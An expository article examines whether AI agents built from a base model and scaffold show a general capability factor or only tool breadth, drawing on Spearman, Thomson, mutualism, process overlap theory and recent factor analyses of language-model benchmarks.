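# Do AI systems with tools show a general capability factor or only a collection of skills?

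## What is a general ability in a system built from parts?

An AI agent is a computer system that takes many steps toward a goal, such as repairing a program or compiling a report from the web. It consists of a base model and a scaffold. The base model is a language model, a neural network that has learned from large amounts of text to produce text in reply. Here, "base model" includes models that developers have trained further for conversation or particular work. The scaffold is software that gives the model instructions, tools, memory and a loop that lets it act repeatedly. "Composite system" is the wider term for any AI system assembled from parts, such as one model with a calculator or a dozen agents dividing up a job.

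AI agents now succeed at very different kinds of work. They may do so through one general ability that they use in every task, or through many separate skills and tools that each help with only some tasks. Psychologists have debated a similar question about people for more than a century, and some researchers now apply the same statistical methods to AI.

### One task, step by step

ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Codex Works*, a newsletter article about OpenAI's programming agent, contains a small example that shows who does what. A user asks Codex to fix a bug in the part of a program that handles logins. The job might run like this:

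| Stage | Base model | Scaffold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start | | Combines the user's request, standing instructions and a list of tools into one text and passes it to the model |
| Look around | Writes a request to open certain files | Checks that the agent has permission, opens the files, adds their contents to the text |
| Find the fault | Reads the code and asks for the existing tests | Runs the tests and returns the error messages |
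| Repair | Infers the cause and writes new code | Saves the change to the file |
| Check | Asks for the tests again, then corrects a complaint from an automatic style checker | Runs tests and checker, returns the output |
| Finish | Writes a closing message and asks for no more tools | Ends the loop and shows the user the result |

In ByteByteGo's account, the model does the reasoning at each step and the "harness", another word for the scaffold, does the rest. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* gives a similar account, in which the loop is the logic that connects the user, model and tools. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right*, however, reserves "scaffolding" for the instructions, tool descriptions and output format, and "harness" for the loop that calls the model and decides when to stop. The distinction rarely matters for measuring ability,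 so "scaffold" can cover both.

Without the scaffold, the base model could still suggest a repair based on code the user pasted in, but it could not run the tests to check whether that repair had broken something else. With a much weaker model, the same scaffold would still execute commands, but they would be useless. According to InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026), the Codex scaffold can run with any model that has a compatible interface, so researchers can hold one part fixed and vary the other.

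The division is less clear than the table suggests. A model can take in only so much text at once, so the scaffold also has to manage what the model sees, and a bad selection can make a capable model perform poorly. InfoQ reports that some of Codex's methods for this came out of bugs that users found.

The division between model and scaffold also depends on the design. In one common arrangement, the scaffold passes every tool result back to the model as text. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* recommends letting the model write short programs that call the tools, filter the results and feed one into the next, which moves decisions about coordination from the scaffold to the model. Anthropic, describing its own product, concludes from this that "a strong coding model is also a strong general agent", and cites strong results on BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web. If programming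 skill does carry over to web research, that is some evidence for a shared ability. But code is an unusually versatile tool, and a model's wide reach could come from that one tool.

### What Spearman found

In *General Intelligence* (1904), the psychologist Charles Spearman compared how boys at a preparatory school ranked in classics, French, English, mathematics, music and the ability to tell apart two tones of similar pitch. For each pair of rankings, he calculated a correlation, a number between −1 and 1. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings agree perfectly, 0 means one does not help predict the other, and a negative value means boys who do well in one tend to do badly in the other.

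All fifteen correlations were positive. The highest, 0.83, was between classics and French. The lowest, 0.40, was between music and telling tones apart, which is surprising because one would expect a special gift to link those two abilities if it linked any. Musical talent correlated more strongly with classics (0.63) than with an ear for pitch. These were tendencies with many exceptions. Spearman remarked that the best musician in the school was far from standing high intellectually.

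When scores on all the tests in a set correlate positively, the pattern is called the positive manifold. A general factor is a single statistical dimension, calculated from a table of these correlations, that accounts for much of what the scores have in common. A test's loading is how strongly it reflects the factor. There can also be narrower dimensions, called group factors, that only some of the tests share. Spearman found one when he compared two Latin exercises with two French ones. He estimated that about a quarter of what each pair had in common was specific to that pair.

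Later research has repeatedly confirmed the pattern. Kyllonen's *Taxonomy of cognitive abilities and measures for assessing artificial intelligence* reports that the main models of human abilities all include a strong general factor, which accounts for 30 to 70% of the differences between people on any test. Researchers still disagree about what produces it.

In 1904, at least, Spearman left open whether the correlations came from one function or several. He attributed them to a "common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)" and gave two examples of how a correlation can arise. The fortunes of two investors rise and fall together if both own shares in the same stock, so the common element is a definite thing. The weather was also thought to vary with sunspots, but through many interacting forces. Spearman considered this difference superficial for his purposes and left the nature of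 the common element for later work.

The difference matters to anyone who wants to predict how a system will behave in new conditions. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* (van der Maas, Kan and colleagues, 2017) illustrates it with thermometers. A factor calculated from the readings of many mediocre thermometers in different places represents temperature, which is real and causes every reading. An economic index, by contrast, summarizes the condition of many firms but doesn't cause it. A general factor in test scores could be like either, and the correlations alone may not be enough to tell which. Van der Maas and colleagues give a case in which one common cause and a network of mutually supporting abilities imply exactly the same correlations.

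They also warn that a factor describes differences between test-takers, so a single factor across a population does not imply a single module in each brain. Similarly, knowing that practice explains why some people play chess better than others tells us almost nothing about how anyone plays chess.

### Two explanations for breadth

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, applies this distinction to AI, using "psychometric *g*" for the statistical regularity and "psychological *g*" for a single capacity that would explain it. With agents, one must also decide what counts as the test-taker. Krakauer argues that giving a model tools, such as a browser or a way to run code, turns it into a different cognitive system from the bare model, and that a pure general factor stops being well defined once tools are part of the system. The last claim seems too strong, because one can calculate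 a factor from any table of scores, including one where each row is a model paired with a scaffold. But the factor becomes harder to interpret, because a high score may reflect the model, the scaffold or a lucky fit between them.

Two hypotheses could explain why an agent succeeds at many tasks. Under *integrated competence*, its parts work through a shared capacity that drives success whichever tools it uses, so its ability should carry over to new tasks and new combinations of tools. Under *tool breadth*, the agent covers many tasks because it has many separate tools or trained skills, each working mostly on its own. That coverage is useful, but it is little evidence that the agent can do a task for which nobody has supplied the tool or the training. Many systems will fall somewhere in between, with a capable model at the center and some specialized tools around it, so the practical question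 is often how much each contributes.

Success on a long list of tests fits both hypotheses. One example is a self-driving car, which Schiestle and Imbrie (2025) use for a related purpose in *AI System-to-Model Innovation*. The car has to detect objects with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Engineers can train a separate network for each sensor and combine the predictions afterward, or train one network on all the signals together. Schiestle and Imbrie note that the two designs can be direct substitutes for detecting objects.

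Suppose two cars, one of each design, spot pedestrians, cyclists and fallen branches equally well in daylight, rain and fog. We could not tell from those scores which car has which design. Testing cars from twenty manufacturers would not tell us either, because a company with more data and better engineers will probably build a better network for every sensor. The scores could therefore all correlate positively even if every car used separate networks. The two designs might perform differently when the only signs of an obstacle are a faint camera signal and a faint radar signal, each too weak to count alone, and the rule for combining predictions does not allow for that.

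The way an AI system is divided into parts is an imperfect guide to whether it has a general ability. A single network can contain largely unrelated skills. For example, a language model trained separately in spreadsheets, web search and programming may have learned three unrelated skills. Conversely, several components can depend on one shared ability if they all send their hard decisions to the same model.

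### Generality by assembly

The idea that people could assemble general intelligence from narrower pieces is older than today's agents. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, proposed comprehensive AI services as an alternative to the single mind-like agent, pursuing its own goals, that much writing on advanced AI had imagined. At the time, most AI in use consisted of separate services such as translation, image recognition and search. Drexler expected their range to grow until it covered practically every task, because one of the services would be developing new services. Complex services would combine more specialized ones, including some that only coordinated the others. Agents would be one kind of product among many. In a talk of the same name, *Reframing Superintelligence* (2018), Drexler said that "comprehensive" in this proposal serves the same purpose as "general" in artificial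 general intelligence (AGI).

On this view, generality belongs to the whole body of services, and no single component needs to have it. This is partly tool breadth on a large scale. Drexler also held that even a perfectly general learning method would make any given competence possible without guaranteeing it, because time, data and computing power are limited. But the proposal leaves room for a good deal of integration. Drexler's example of a bounded service is translation, which would improve with deep knowledge of history, psychology, chemistry and many other subjects, so a narrow task may call for a very broad model. The coordinating services also have to interpret a request and choose the right specialist. If one capable model does all of that, much of the system's generality may be in that model.

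Language models then brought many of the separate services together in one system, and developers began to build new parts around it. In 2024 the Berkeley Artificial Intelligence Research lab popularized the name "compound AI systems" for such combinations. Schiestle and Imbrie define a compound system more precisely as at least one AI model plus other components that change the data in ways the model did not learn. Even a step that rewrites a user's question before it reaches the model counts as a component. Under this definition, eight separately trained models and a mechanism for choosing among them form a compound system, but a model made of eight expert subnetworks trained together is still a single model.

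Parts of a system can move into the model itself. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, used one network to propose moves and another to judge positions, and its successor AlphaGo Zero combined the two. Users found that models did better when prompted to write out their reasoning, and OpenAI then trained its o1 model to reason that way without the prompt. Schiestle and Imbrie see such cases as a regular pattern in which innovations start in the system and later move into the model. This makes it harder to compare agents over time, because a skill that the scaffold provided one year can be part of the base model the next, and a rising score for the model alone may reflect only that shift.

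By late 2026, agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they work alone or in large teams. Some psychologists have argued that groups of people have a general ability of their own. Whether teams of agents do too is a separate question.

### Why evaluators of dangerous capabilities care

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI system could seriously help someone cause severe harm, for instance through cyberattacks or biological weapons. Evaluators cannot try every harmful task with every set of tools, so they must generalize from the cases they try. Which generalizations are justified depends on whether the system has a general capability factor or only a collection of skills.

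If integrated competence is closer to the truth, rising scores on harmless tasks are an early warning of harmful capabilities too, and evaluators should expect a strong model to make good use of a tool added after testing. If tool breadth is closer to the truth, the general score is a poor guide to whether an agent can carry out a particular attack. A broadly impressive agent might lack the one skill the attack requires, and a mediocre agent might gain that skill from a single added component, such as a program that searches software for exploitable flaws, while its average over a hundred ordinary tasks barely changes. Evaluators would miss that change if they tested only the base model or the agent with its earlier tools.

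## What can factor analysis show, and what can it not?

Researchers calculate a general capability score from a table of results with a row for each AI system and a column for each test. Factor analysis is a family of methods for describing such a table with fewer numbers than it contains.

### The one-factor model

The simplest version treats every score as

score = loading × factor + remainder

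The factor has one value for each test-taker, and the loading has one value for each test. The remainder is the part of a score that the factor doesn't explain, such as a knack for that test, luck or a marking error. Researchers first rescale the scores so that every test has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the remainders are unrelated to the factor and to one another, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings, so tests with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 should correlate at 0.72.

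Spearman's four school subjects fit this model quite well. Classics correlated at 0.83 with French, 0.78 with English and 0.70 with mathematics. French correlated at 0.67 with both English and mathematics, and English at 0.64 with mathematics. Loadings of 0.95 for classics, 0.86 for French, 0.81 for English and 0.76 for mathematics reproduce all six correlations to within 0.03.

We can also check the one-factor model without estimating loadings. Four tests can be split into two pairs in three ways. For each split, we multiply the correlation between the tests in one pair by the correlation between the tests in the other. Under the one-factor model, each result equals the product of all four loadings, so the three results should be equal. For the school subjects they are 0.53, 0.52 and 0.47. Spearman called the orderly pattern behind this agreement a hierarchy, and by 1912 he was treating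 it as proof of a general factor.

Some of the remainder is only measurement error. Spearman corrected for it by dividing a correlation by a measure of how well repeated gradings agreed. In a village school with 24 pupils, this raised the average correlation between intelligence and sensory discrimination from 0.38 to 1.01, but a true correlation cannot exceed 1. Spearman combined this with results from a second method and concluded that the true correlation was 1. It seems more likely that such a large correction, based on so few pupils, was not very accurate.

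### Principal components and parallel analysis

Many AI studies use principal component analysis instead. The first component is the weighted sum of the rescaled scores that varies most between test-takers, with the squared weights adding up to 1. Each later component is the sum of this kind that varies most among those uncorrelated with the earlier components. A component's variance is its eigenvalue. With four tests, the eigenvalues add up to 4. The first eigenvalue for Spearman's four subjects is 3.15, so the first component explains 79% of the variance. Krakauer defines the general factor of language models as a first principal component.

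A component differs slightly from a factor because it includes some of the variance specific to each test. Suppose four tests all correlate at 1/3. The one-factor model gives each test a loading of 0.58, the square root of 1/3, and the factor accounts for a third of the variance. The first component accounts for half of the variance. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, objects that component methods ignore measurement error and so produce capability estimates that fit the particular benchmarks too closely.

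The percentage also depends on the number of tests. With forty tests that all correlate at 1/3, the first component explains only 35%. A higher percentage from five AI benchmarks than from a long series of human tests is therefore not by itself evidence of a stronger factor. When all the correlations are positive, every test is mathematically guaranteed to have a positive weight on the first component, so the positive weights are not a separate finding.

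Even random scores have a largest component. Horn introduced parallel analysis in 1965 to avoid mistaking such a component for a real one. The researcher shuffles the scores within each column to destroy any real connection between tests, recalculates the eigenvalues, and repeats this many times. A component counts only if its eigenvalue is larger than those the shuffled tables usually produce. The Kaiser criterion, a cruder rule, keeps every component with an eigenvalue above 1, so it can keep components that reflect only chance. When van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues simulated 1,000 people with 16 unrelated abilities in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (2006), the largest eigenvalue was about 1.2, and a smaller sample would typically give a higher one. Parallel analysis can show that correlations are unlikely to be due to sampling chance, but real correlations can still have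 many causes.

### Group factors

One factor is rarely enough for a varied set of tests. Kyllonen describes how Thurstone gave a broader range of tests to college students and, in 1938, reported seven narrower abilities, including verbal comprehension, number facility and spatial visualization. Later researchers reconciled these group factors with Spearman's general factor in two ways. In a hierarchical model, the general factor affects the group factors, which in turn affect the tests. In a bifactor model, each test depends directly on both:

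score = general loading × general factor + group loading × group factor + remainder

Suppose that two programming tests correlate at 0.6, two web research tests also correlate at 0.6, and tests of different kinds correlate at 0.3. A bifactor model can reproduce these correlations if every test has a loading of 0.55 on the general factor and 0.55 on its own group factor. The general factor then contributes 0.3 to every correlation, and the group factor adds another 0.3 between tests of the same kind. A hierarchical model with a programming factor and a research factor that correlate at 0.5 produces the same correlations.

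The first component explains 55% of the variance here, more than in the example where all four tests correlated at 1/3 and there were no groups. The second eigenvalue is exactly 1, so the Kaiser criterion would miss the two groups. A large first component is therefore poor evidence that narrower abilities don't matter.

The choice of tests also affects which factors appear. Carroll reanalyzed 460 datasets and found a general factor above eight broad abilities, but Kyllonen reports that researchers still disagree about several of these abilities, including whether mathematical ability should rank higher in the hierarchy. Johnson, who helped develop a rival model, remarked that factor analysis "spits back at us only what we put into it". If a set of AI benchmarks contains ten programming tests and one chess test, its "general" factor will probably reflect mostly programming ability.

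### Item response theory

For tasks that a system either completes or fails, researchers often use item response theory. Its simplest model is

P(success) = σ(ability − difficulty)

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. A system whose ability equals the difficulty of a task succeeds half the time. If its ability is one unit higher it succeeds 73% of the time, if two units higher 88%, and if two units lower 12%. More elaborate versions multiply the difference by a number for each task, its discrimination, which plays much the same role as a loading.

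Ability and difficulty are on one scale, so researchers can compare systems that attempted different tasks, as long as enough tasks or systems overlap to link the results. This is useful in AI because new benchmarks keep replacing old ones. But the formula contains only one ability, so researchers who use it are assuming a single dimension. That assumption would be wrong if, for example, strong systems often failed easy tasks that weaker systems completed. Even a good fit would not establish the cause, because networks of separate abilities can also lead mathematically to item response models, as van der Maas and colleagues explain in their 2017 paper.

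### A single cause, or many overlapping ones?

A general factor does not have to come from a single cause, though that is the obvious explanation. Spearman later suggested that the cause was a kind of mental energy, and others have suggested processing speed, working memory or brain size. According to van der Maas and colleagues, there is ample evidence that such things matter to intelligence, but researchers have not accepted any of them as the one cause. The best argument for a single cause may be the factor's stability. Krakauer cites research in which general factors from different sets of tests correlated above 0.95. The factor also predicts school results, job performance and health. But a good index could be just as stable and predict the same things without causing them.

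Thomson (1916), in *A Hierarchy without a General Factor*, showed that Spearman's evidence was compatible with having no general factor at all. The demonstration used dice. Each imaginary boy took ten tests, and the score on a test was the total of certain dice. Of the 145 dice, 109 counted toward one test only. The other 36 counted toward several tests, but never more than five of the ten. The expected correlation between two tests depends only on how many dice they share:

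correlation = shared dice / √(dice in one test × dice in the other)

One test used 20 dice and another 21, with five in common, so their expected correlation was 0.24.

Thomson and some students threw 5,220 dice to produce test results for a class of 36, with no general factor. They then applied Spearman's criterion, which measures how closely the columns of the correlation table follow one another. A value of 1 was supposed to indicate a general factor, and the dice averaged 1.04, or 1.01 on a stricter version. Thomson also worked out the correlations for ten tests with a general factor, which consisted of 19 dice that counted toward every test. The two tables differed by only 0.016 on average, and Thomson estimated that it would take more than a thousand subjects to tell them apart.

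Spearman had argued that group factors would produce obvious clusters, with high correlations inside each group and low ones elsewhere. Thomson pointed out that this assumes the groups don't overlap. If a test can belong to several groups, the clusters blur into a smooth gradient. Thomson had to arrange the overlaps carefully to get this result, and Spearman complained about the arrangement. It makes Thomson's explanation look less likely, but it doesn't invalidate the counterexample. Thomson concluded that the existence of general ability was "an entirely open question", not that it was a fiction.

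Thomson's later model needed no special arrangement. In this model, each test draws at random on a large pool of small mental elements, which Thomson called bonds and never defined. Suppose one test uses 64% of the pool and another uses 36%. By chance they will share about 23% of the pool, and the expected correlation is √(0.64 × 0.36), or 0.48. The one-factor model gives the same correlation for loadings of 0.8 and 0.6. In *Measuring mental capacity* (2013), Bartholomew, Allerhand and Deary call the two models statistically indistinguishable, though they imply very different things about how the brain works.

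Critics of the bonds model have therefore looked for other evidence. Jensen and Eysenck argued that some very narrow tests have high loadings, which would be unexpected if high loadings came from using many bonds. They also argued that brain damage can destroy one ability and spare the rest. Van der Maas and colleagues doubt that these findings are robust.

### Six tools and four tasks

The same argument applies to AI agents. Suppose that developers can give an agent any of six tools, and that evaluators set it four tasks:

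| Task | Tools it needs |
| --- | --- |
| Plan a trip abroad | Browser, translator, map |
| Analyze a company's accounts | Browser, spreadsheet, code runner |
| Record foreign receipts | Translator, spreadsheet, image reader |
| Measure forest loss from satellite photos | Map, code runner, image reader |

Each task needs three tools, and any two tasks have exactly one in common. An agent's score on a task is the number of required tools it has, from 0 to 3. Suppose half of all agents have a browser, half have a translator, and so on, and having one tool makes an agent no more likely to have another.

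Every score is then the sum of three independent parts. If each part has variance v, the score has variance 3v. Any two tasks share one part, so their covariance is v and their correlation is v/3v, or 1/3. With four such tasks, the first eigenvalue is 1 + 3 × 1/3 = 2, and the first component explains 50% of the variance. The other three eigenvalues are 2/3 each, so only the first component meets the Kaiser criterion. The one-factor model fits perfectly, even though no tool helps with more than two of the four tasks.

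In practice, agents that have one tool will often have others, because a developer with more money and staff can add more of them. If the correlation between any two tools is 0.5, the variance of a score rises to 6v, with 3v from the tools themselves and 3v from the correlations between them. The covariance of two tasks is the sum of the covariances of the nine pairs that combine a tool from one task with a tool from the other. One pair is the shared tool with itself, which contributes v, and the other eight contribute 0.5v each, for a total of 5v. The correlation between tasks is now 5/6. The first eigenvalue is 3.5, so tool breadth alone has produced a strong general factor, with the first component explaining 87.5% of the variance.

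Most of this strength arises because systems that have one tool tend to have the others. If each of the four tasks used three tools that no other task used, and every two tools correlated at 0.5, the tasks would still correlate at 0.75 and the first component would explain 81% of the variance.

Tools that correlate at 0.5 do have a common cause, which is the developer's budget. But the budget is not a capacity of the agent, and it will not help the agent with a task if the agent lacks the tool for it.

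Tredoux (2025), in *A Gaggle of g's*, defends Spearman by arguing that if any bond can contribute to any test, bonds are just general ability divided into pieces, and the share of them that a test uses is its loading on the general factor. That seems a fair criticism of Thomson's later model but not of this example, where each of the six tools is useless for half the tasks. Tredoux also points out that the steps of a complex problem depend on one another, so an explanation of intelligence has to include how the mind organizes the work.

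This second point does apply to the example. An agent with a map, a code runner and an image reader won't measure forest loss unless its base model uses them sensibly, and that skill could be the shared capacity that integrated competence requires. The score in the example is just a count of tools, which leaves this skill out. The example proves that separate tools can produce a strong general factor, but whether they do in real agents depends on how much of the difference in scores comes from having the tools and how much from using them well.

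### Abilities that help one another grow

Van der Maas and colleagues proposed another explanation in 2006, called mutualism. Abilities start out unrelated but help one another develop. For example, a better short-term memory helps a child to learn better strategies, and better strategies make memory more efficient. The equation comes from ecology, where biologists use it for species that benefit one another:

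dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ

Here xᵢ is the level of ability i, aᵢ is its growth rate, and Kᵢ is the limit it would reach by itself. Mᵢⱼ is how strongly ability j boosts the growth of ability i, and the sum runs over all the other abilities. Growth stops when xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼ, so each ability ends at its own limit plus the contributions of the others.

Van der Maas and colleagues simulated 1,000 people with 16 abilities under three sets of assumptions. When the limits on the abilities were independent and no ability boosted another, the correlations between abilities were close to 0. When the limits correlated at 0.5, as they might with a single cause, still without boosting, the abilities correlated at about 0.5 and one factor fitted well. The correlations were again about 0.5 and one factor fitted well when the limits were independent but every ability boosted every other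 with a strength of 0.05.

Such weak help is enough because, with these values in the equation, the final level of each ability is proportional to its own limit plus a fifth of the sum of all sixteen limits. Every ability therefore includes the same sum, although no limit depends on any other. One person may have a high sum because of an exceptional memory, another because of a gift for language, and a third because they have no serious weakness, so the sum is not a single thing inside the person.

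Mutualism can also produce group factors. When abilities helped others in their own group with a strength of 0.08 and those in other groups with a strength of 0.02, the simulation produced four group factors with a general factor above them. Mutualism also makes loadings hard to interpret. The ability with the highest loading was the one that helped the others most in one simulation and the one that received the most help in another.

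Gignac has argued that the general factor is already stable by the age of three, whereas mutualism seems to require correlations that build up through childhood. Van der Maas and Kan have disputed the premise. In the 2006 paper, van der Maas and his colleagues accept that a strong general factor in infancy would be a problem for their model.

Mutualism might describe skills that a language model learns together if, for example, training in programming also improves its legal reasoning. It describes separate tools poorly, because giving an agent a browser does not improve its calculator.

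### Processes that overlap

Process overlap theory, which Kovacs and Conway proposed in 2016, is closer to Thomson's account but gives the shared elements a psychological meaning. Conway, Kovacs and colleagues (2021), in *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*, explain that a test question usually requires several processes. Some belong to one domain, such as spatial or verbal thinking. Others control attention, for instance by keeping a goal in mind or ignoring distractions, and many different tests require them. But no single process is necessary for every question.

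The theory has its own item response model, in which the probability of success is a product with one term for each domain:

P(success) = σ(attention) × σ(spatial) × …

Each σ is the S-shaped curve from before, applied to a sum over the processes in that domain. Each process contributes the question's discrimination multiplied by the difference between the person's ability and the difficulty. Strength in one spatial process can make up for weakness in another, but it can't make up for poor control of attention. If a person has a 50% chance of passing the attention part of a question and a 90% chance of passing the spatial part, the chance of success is 45%. Perfect spatial ability would raise it only to 50%. Weak attention therefore lowers scores on many kinds of test.

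Kovacs and Conway report that data simulated from this model, which contains no single general ability, still fit a hierarchical model with a general factor at the top. In *What Is IQ?*, they therefore treat IQ as an index of performance, not its cause. Attention is the least developed part of the theory, and Conway and colleagues admit that the original version treated the attention system as a black box. When they reanalyzed three datasets, the results for their simulated model did not match those for a prominent model of executive functions, the abilities that control thought and action. They attribute the mismatch largely to flaws in the methods of earlier studies.

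Process overlap seems the closest of these explanations to how an agent works. An agent can fail at web research because its base model loses track of the goal or because its browser can't open a page, and doing one of these well doesn't make up for failing at the other. A general factor could then arise because many tasks depend on the same few functions of the base model, such as planning, choosing a tool and noticing mistakes. How far that counts as integrated competence would depend on how many tasks need those functions and whether the functions still work with unfamiliar tools.

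### A factor belongs to a sample

All of these calculations are based on differences between test-takers, so the result depends on who is in the sample. The six-tool example shows how large this effect can be. The tools, tasks and scoring are the same throughout the table below.

| Agents in the sample | Correlation between any two tasks | Variance explained by the first component |
| --- | --- | --- |
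| Every agent has exactly three tools, in all possible combinations | −1/3 | 33%, tied with two others |
| Each tool is present or absent independently | 1/3 | 50% |
| Tools correlate at 0.5 | 5/6 | 87.5% |
| Half the agents have all six tools and half have none | 1 | 100% |
| Every agent has the same tools | Undefined | No component |

The negative correlations in the first row arise because each tool adds a point on two tasks. Every agent with three tools therefore has a total of 6, and can score higher on one task only by scoring lower on others. Agents with the same total can also have very different scores. An agent with a browser, a translator and a map scores 3 on planning a trip and 1 on every other task. A second agent, with a spreadsheet instead of the map, scores 2 on three tasks and 0 on forest loss. If each task requires all its tools, the first agent can plan the trip, but the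 second can't complete any of the tasks.

The last row might describe a thousand copies of one excellent agent. Even if they succeeded at everything, there would be no general factor, because there would be no differences between them to explain. Similarly, a benchmark becomes useless for factor analysis when all the leading models score close to 100%, as Krakauer notes.

Correlations between abilities depend partly on who is tested, as Spearman found in 1904. Correlations between subjects were lower at Columbia University than at the preparatory school, which Spearman attributed to university students concentrating on a few chosen subjects. At the preparatory school, the correlation between schoolwork and telling tones apart was 0.45 when the lists mixed older and younger boys, and 0.69 after Spearman removed the effect of age. Differences in size and release date can similarly distort correlations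 between AI systems' scores, though they may well raise them instead of lowering them.

### What the correlations can settle

A table of correlations can rule out some explanations. If tools were independent and no two tasks shared one, task scores would not correlate, so a positive manifold too strong to be chance rules out that version of the tool-breadth explanation. If the three products from Spearman's four subjects had differed by more than sampling error, one factor would not have been enough. Some forms of mutualism can also be distinguished from a factor model. Van der Maas and colleagues mention one in which abilities help one another in a circle, which produces correlations that no factor model can reproduce.

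The correlations are also useful for prediction, whatever causes them. If a new agent is similar to those in the sample, its results on some tests will help predict its results on the others. The prediction is much less reliable for an agent built differently, or for a task that needs a new tool.

But we can't identify the cause from correlations when two explanations predict the same ones. A second population of agents could have no separate tools, only a single capacity that accounts for a third of the variance on every task, with the rest specific to each task. Their correlations would all be 1/3, the same as for agents with six independent tools. Testing a million agents from each population would measure the correlations more precisely but wouldn't distinguish the two explanations.

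An experiment could quickly distinguish the two populations. In the first, removing the translator from agents that have one would lower their scores on planning a trip and recording receipts, but not on the other two tasks. In the second, weakening the shared capacity would lower all four scores.

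## Do language models show a general factor?

Language models show a general factor in the statistical sense. Models that do well on one test usually do well on the others, and in most studies a single dimension accounts for between half and four-fifths of the differences in scores. Researchers disagree about how many narrower factors there are and what the general factor reflects.

### The first two studies

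Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) published the first factor analysis of language models in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*. They used published results for 29 models on 27 of the 34 tasks in HELM, a large collection of tests. The tasks included solving arithmetic word problems, summarizing news articles and predicting the next piece of a text. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56.

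They chose the number of factors with the Hull method, which weighs how well a statistical model fits the data against how many factors it needs. This gave three factors, which together explained 82% of the variance and which they interpreted as comprehension, reasoning and language modeling (skill at predicting text). Comprehension correlated at 0.51 with reasoning and at 0.43 with language modeling, so a general factor could underlie all three. But the correlation between reasoning and language modeling was only 0.22 and might be due to chance.

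The three-factor model fit poorly, as Burnell and colleagues expected with so few language models. A second, Bayesian analysis produced similar factors. But the reasoning factor depends heavily on two closely related OpenAI models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, which account for more than three-quarters of the variance in reasoning scores. Both scored above 3 on this factor, while no other model scored much above 1.

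The separate language-modeling factor may exist because only some of the 29 models had gone through instruction tuning, which is further training to follow users' requests. Tuned models tended to be better at reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) and worse at predicting text (−0.50). If every model in the sample had been tuned, this contrast would have disappeared, and perhaps the factor would have too.

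Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, used a much larger sample of 591 models from a public Hugging Face leaderboard. Their twelve tests covered reasoning, mathematics, reading and specialist knowledge. All the correlations between tests were positive, from 0.35 to 0.99, with an average of 0.73. The general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance. For people, they give an average correlation of 0.45 to 0.50 and a general factor that explains 40 to 50% of the variance.

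Ilić and Gignac had expected a hierarchical model with four group factors, but it gave impossible estimates, including negative variances. Parallel analysis suggested one factor, yet a one-factor model fit poorly. A bifactor model fit acceptably. It had a general factor, one group factor for knowledge and reading, and three extra links between pairs of similar tests. Because they settled on this model after seeing the data, it needs to be confirmed on other language models.

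The comparison with people also needs care because some of the tests were long and many were alike. Long tests have less measurement error, which raises correlations, and one of these had 10,042 questions. The average correlation among the six shortest tests was 0.63. Nine of the twelve tests came from MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams, and the three tests of specialist knowledge correlated at 0.98 or 0.99, so they were nearly one test counted three times.

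### Intelligence or achievement?

Ilić and Gignac call their factor "artificial general ability" and leave open whether it represents intelligence or only achievement. Gignac and Szodorai had earlier argued that a test of intelligence must use novel problems. A student who has worked through every past exam may get top marks in twelve subjects without being good at a thirteenth. Language models train on so much text that it is hard to know which questions are new to them.

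They also cite the psychologist Douglas Detterman, who argued that Watson, the IBM program that beat two *Jeopardy!* champions in 2011, was designed for quiz questions and would probably do badly at reasoning. He thought a better test would be a new set of IQ questions, written by experts on human intelligence, for which developers could not supply data or algorithms afterward. The twelve benchmarks were public and well known, so they fell far short of this standard, although developers are not supposed to train models on them.

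If the factor is mostly achievement, the models' breadth could be a form of tool breadth, with separately learned skills that all improve when a developer trains on better text. But achievement doesn't rule out integrated competence, because a shared capacity could explain how a model learns so many subjects from the same text.

### How independent are 591 models?

Anyone can download an open model, train it a little further and upload the result under a new name, so a leaderboard can contain many near-duplicates. The leaderboard had 3,862 entries when Ilić and Gignac collected their data in March 2024. They removed near-duplicates by clustering and dropped models that were no longer on the site, leaving 2,415. They then treated models with similar names and the same number of parameters (the adjustable values in a neural network) as duplicates, which reduced the set to 591.

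Two versions of one base model can have completely different names, so a model's name is weak evidence of which base model it came from. The median size in the sample was 7.24 billion parameters, almost exactly the size of Mistral 7B, an open model that many developers were adapting at the time. The 591 models in the sample may therefore be mostly versions of a few base models rather than independently developed systems.

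This mainly affects the precision of the results. With 591 independent models, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.73 would run from about 0.69 to 0.77. If the models were slight variations on ten originals, it would run from about 0.19 to 0.93. The true width is probably somewhere in between, since further training can change a model a good deal. Ilić and Gignac got very similar results from samples of 591, 1,599 and 2,415 models, but this is only modestly reassuring, because the smaller samples came from the largest one and probably contain many of the same model families.

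The distribution of scores may also have raised the correlations. On the two history tests, models seem to have split into a high-scoring group and a low-scoring group, with few in the middle. This resembles the sample in which half the agents had all six tools and half had none.

### Newer evidence

Two studies from 2026 used data from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models itself under uniform conditions. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analyzed 156 models on ten benchmarks. Parallel analysis supported one factor, which explained 75% of the variance, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, used a July 2026 snapshot with twelve benchmarks, including tests of professional work and tool use. Only 96 configurations (models at particular reasoning settings) had scores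 on all twelve. The average correlation between benchmarks was 0.79, and the first component explained 79.4% of the variance. The two studies' results agree well, but they are not fully independent because they come from the same leaderboard.

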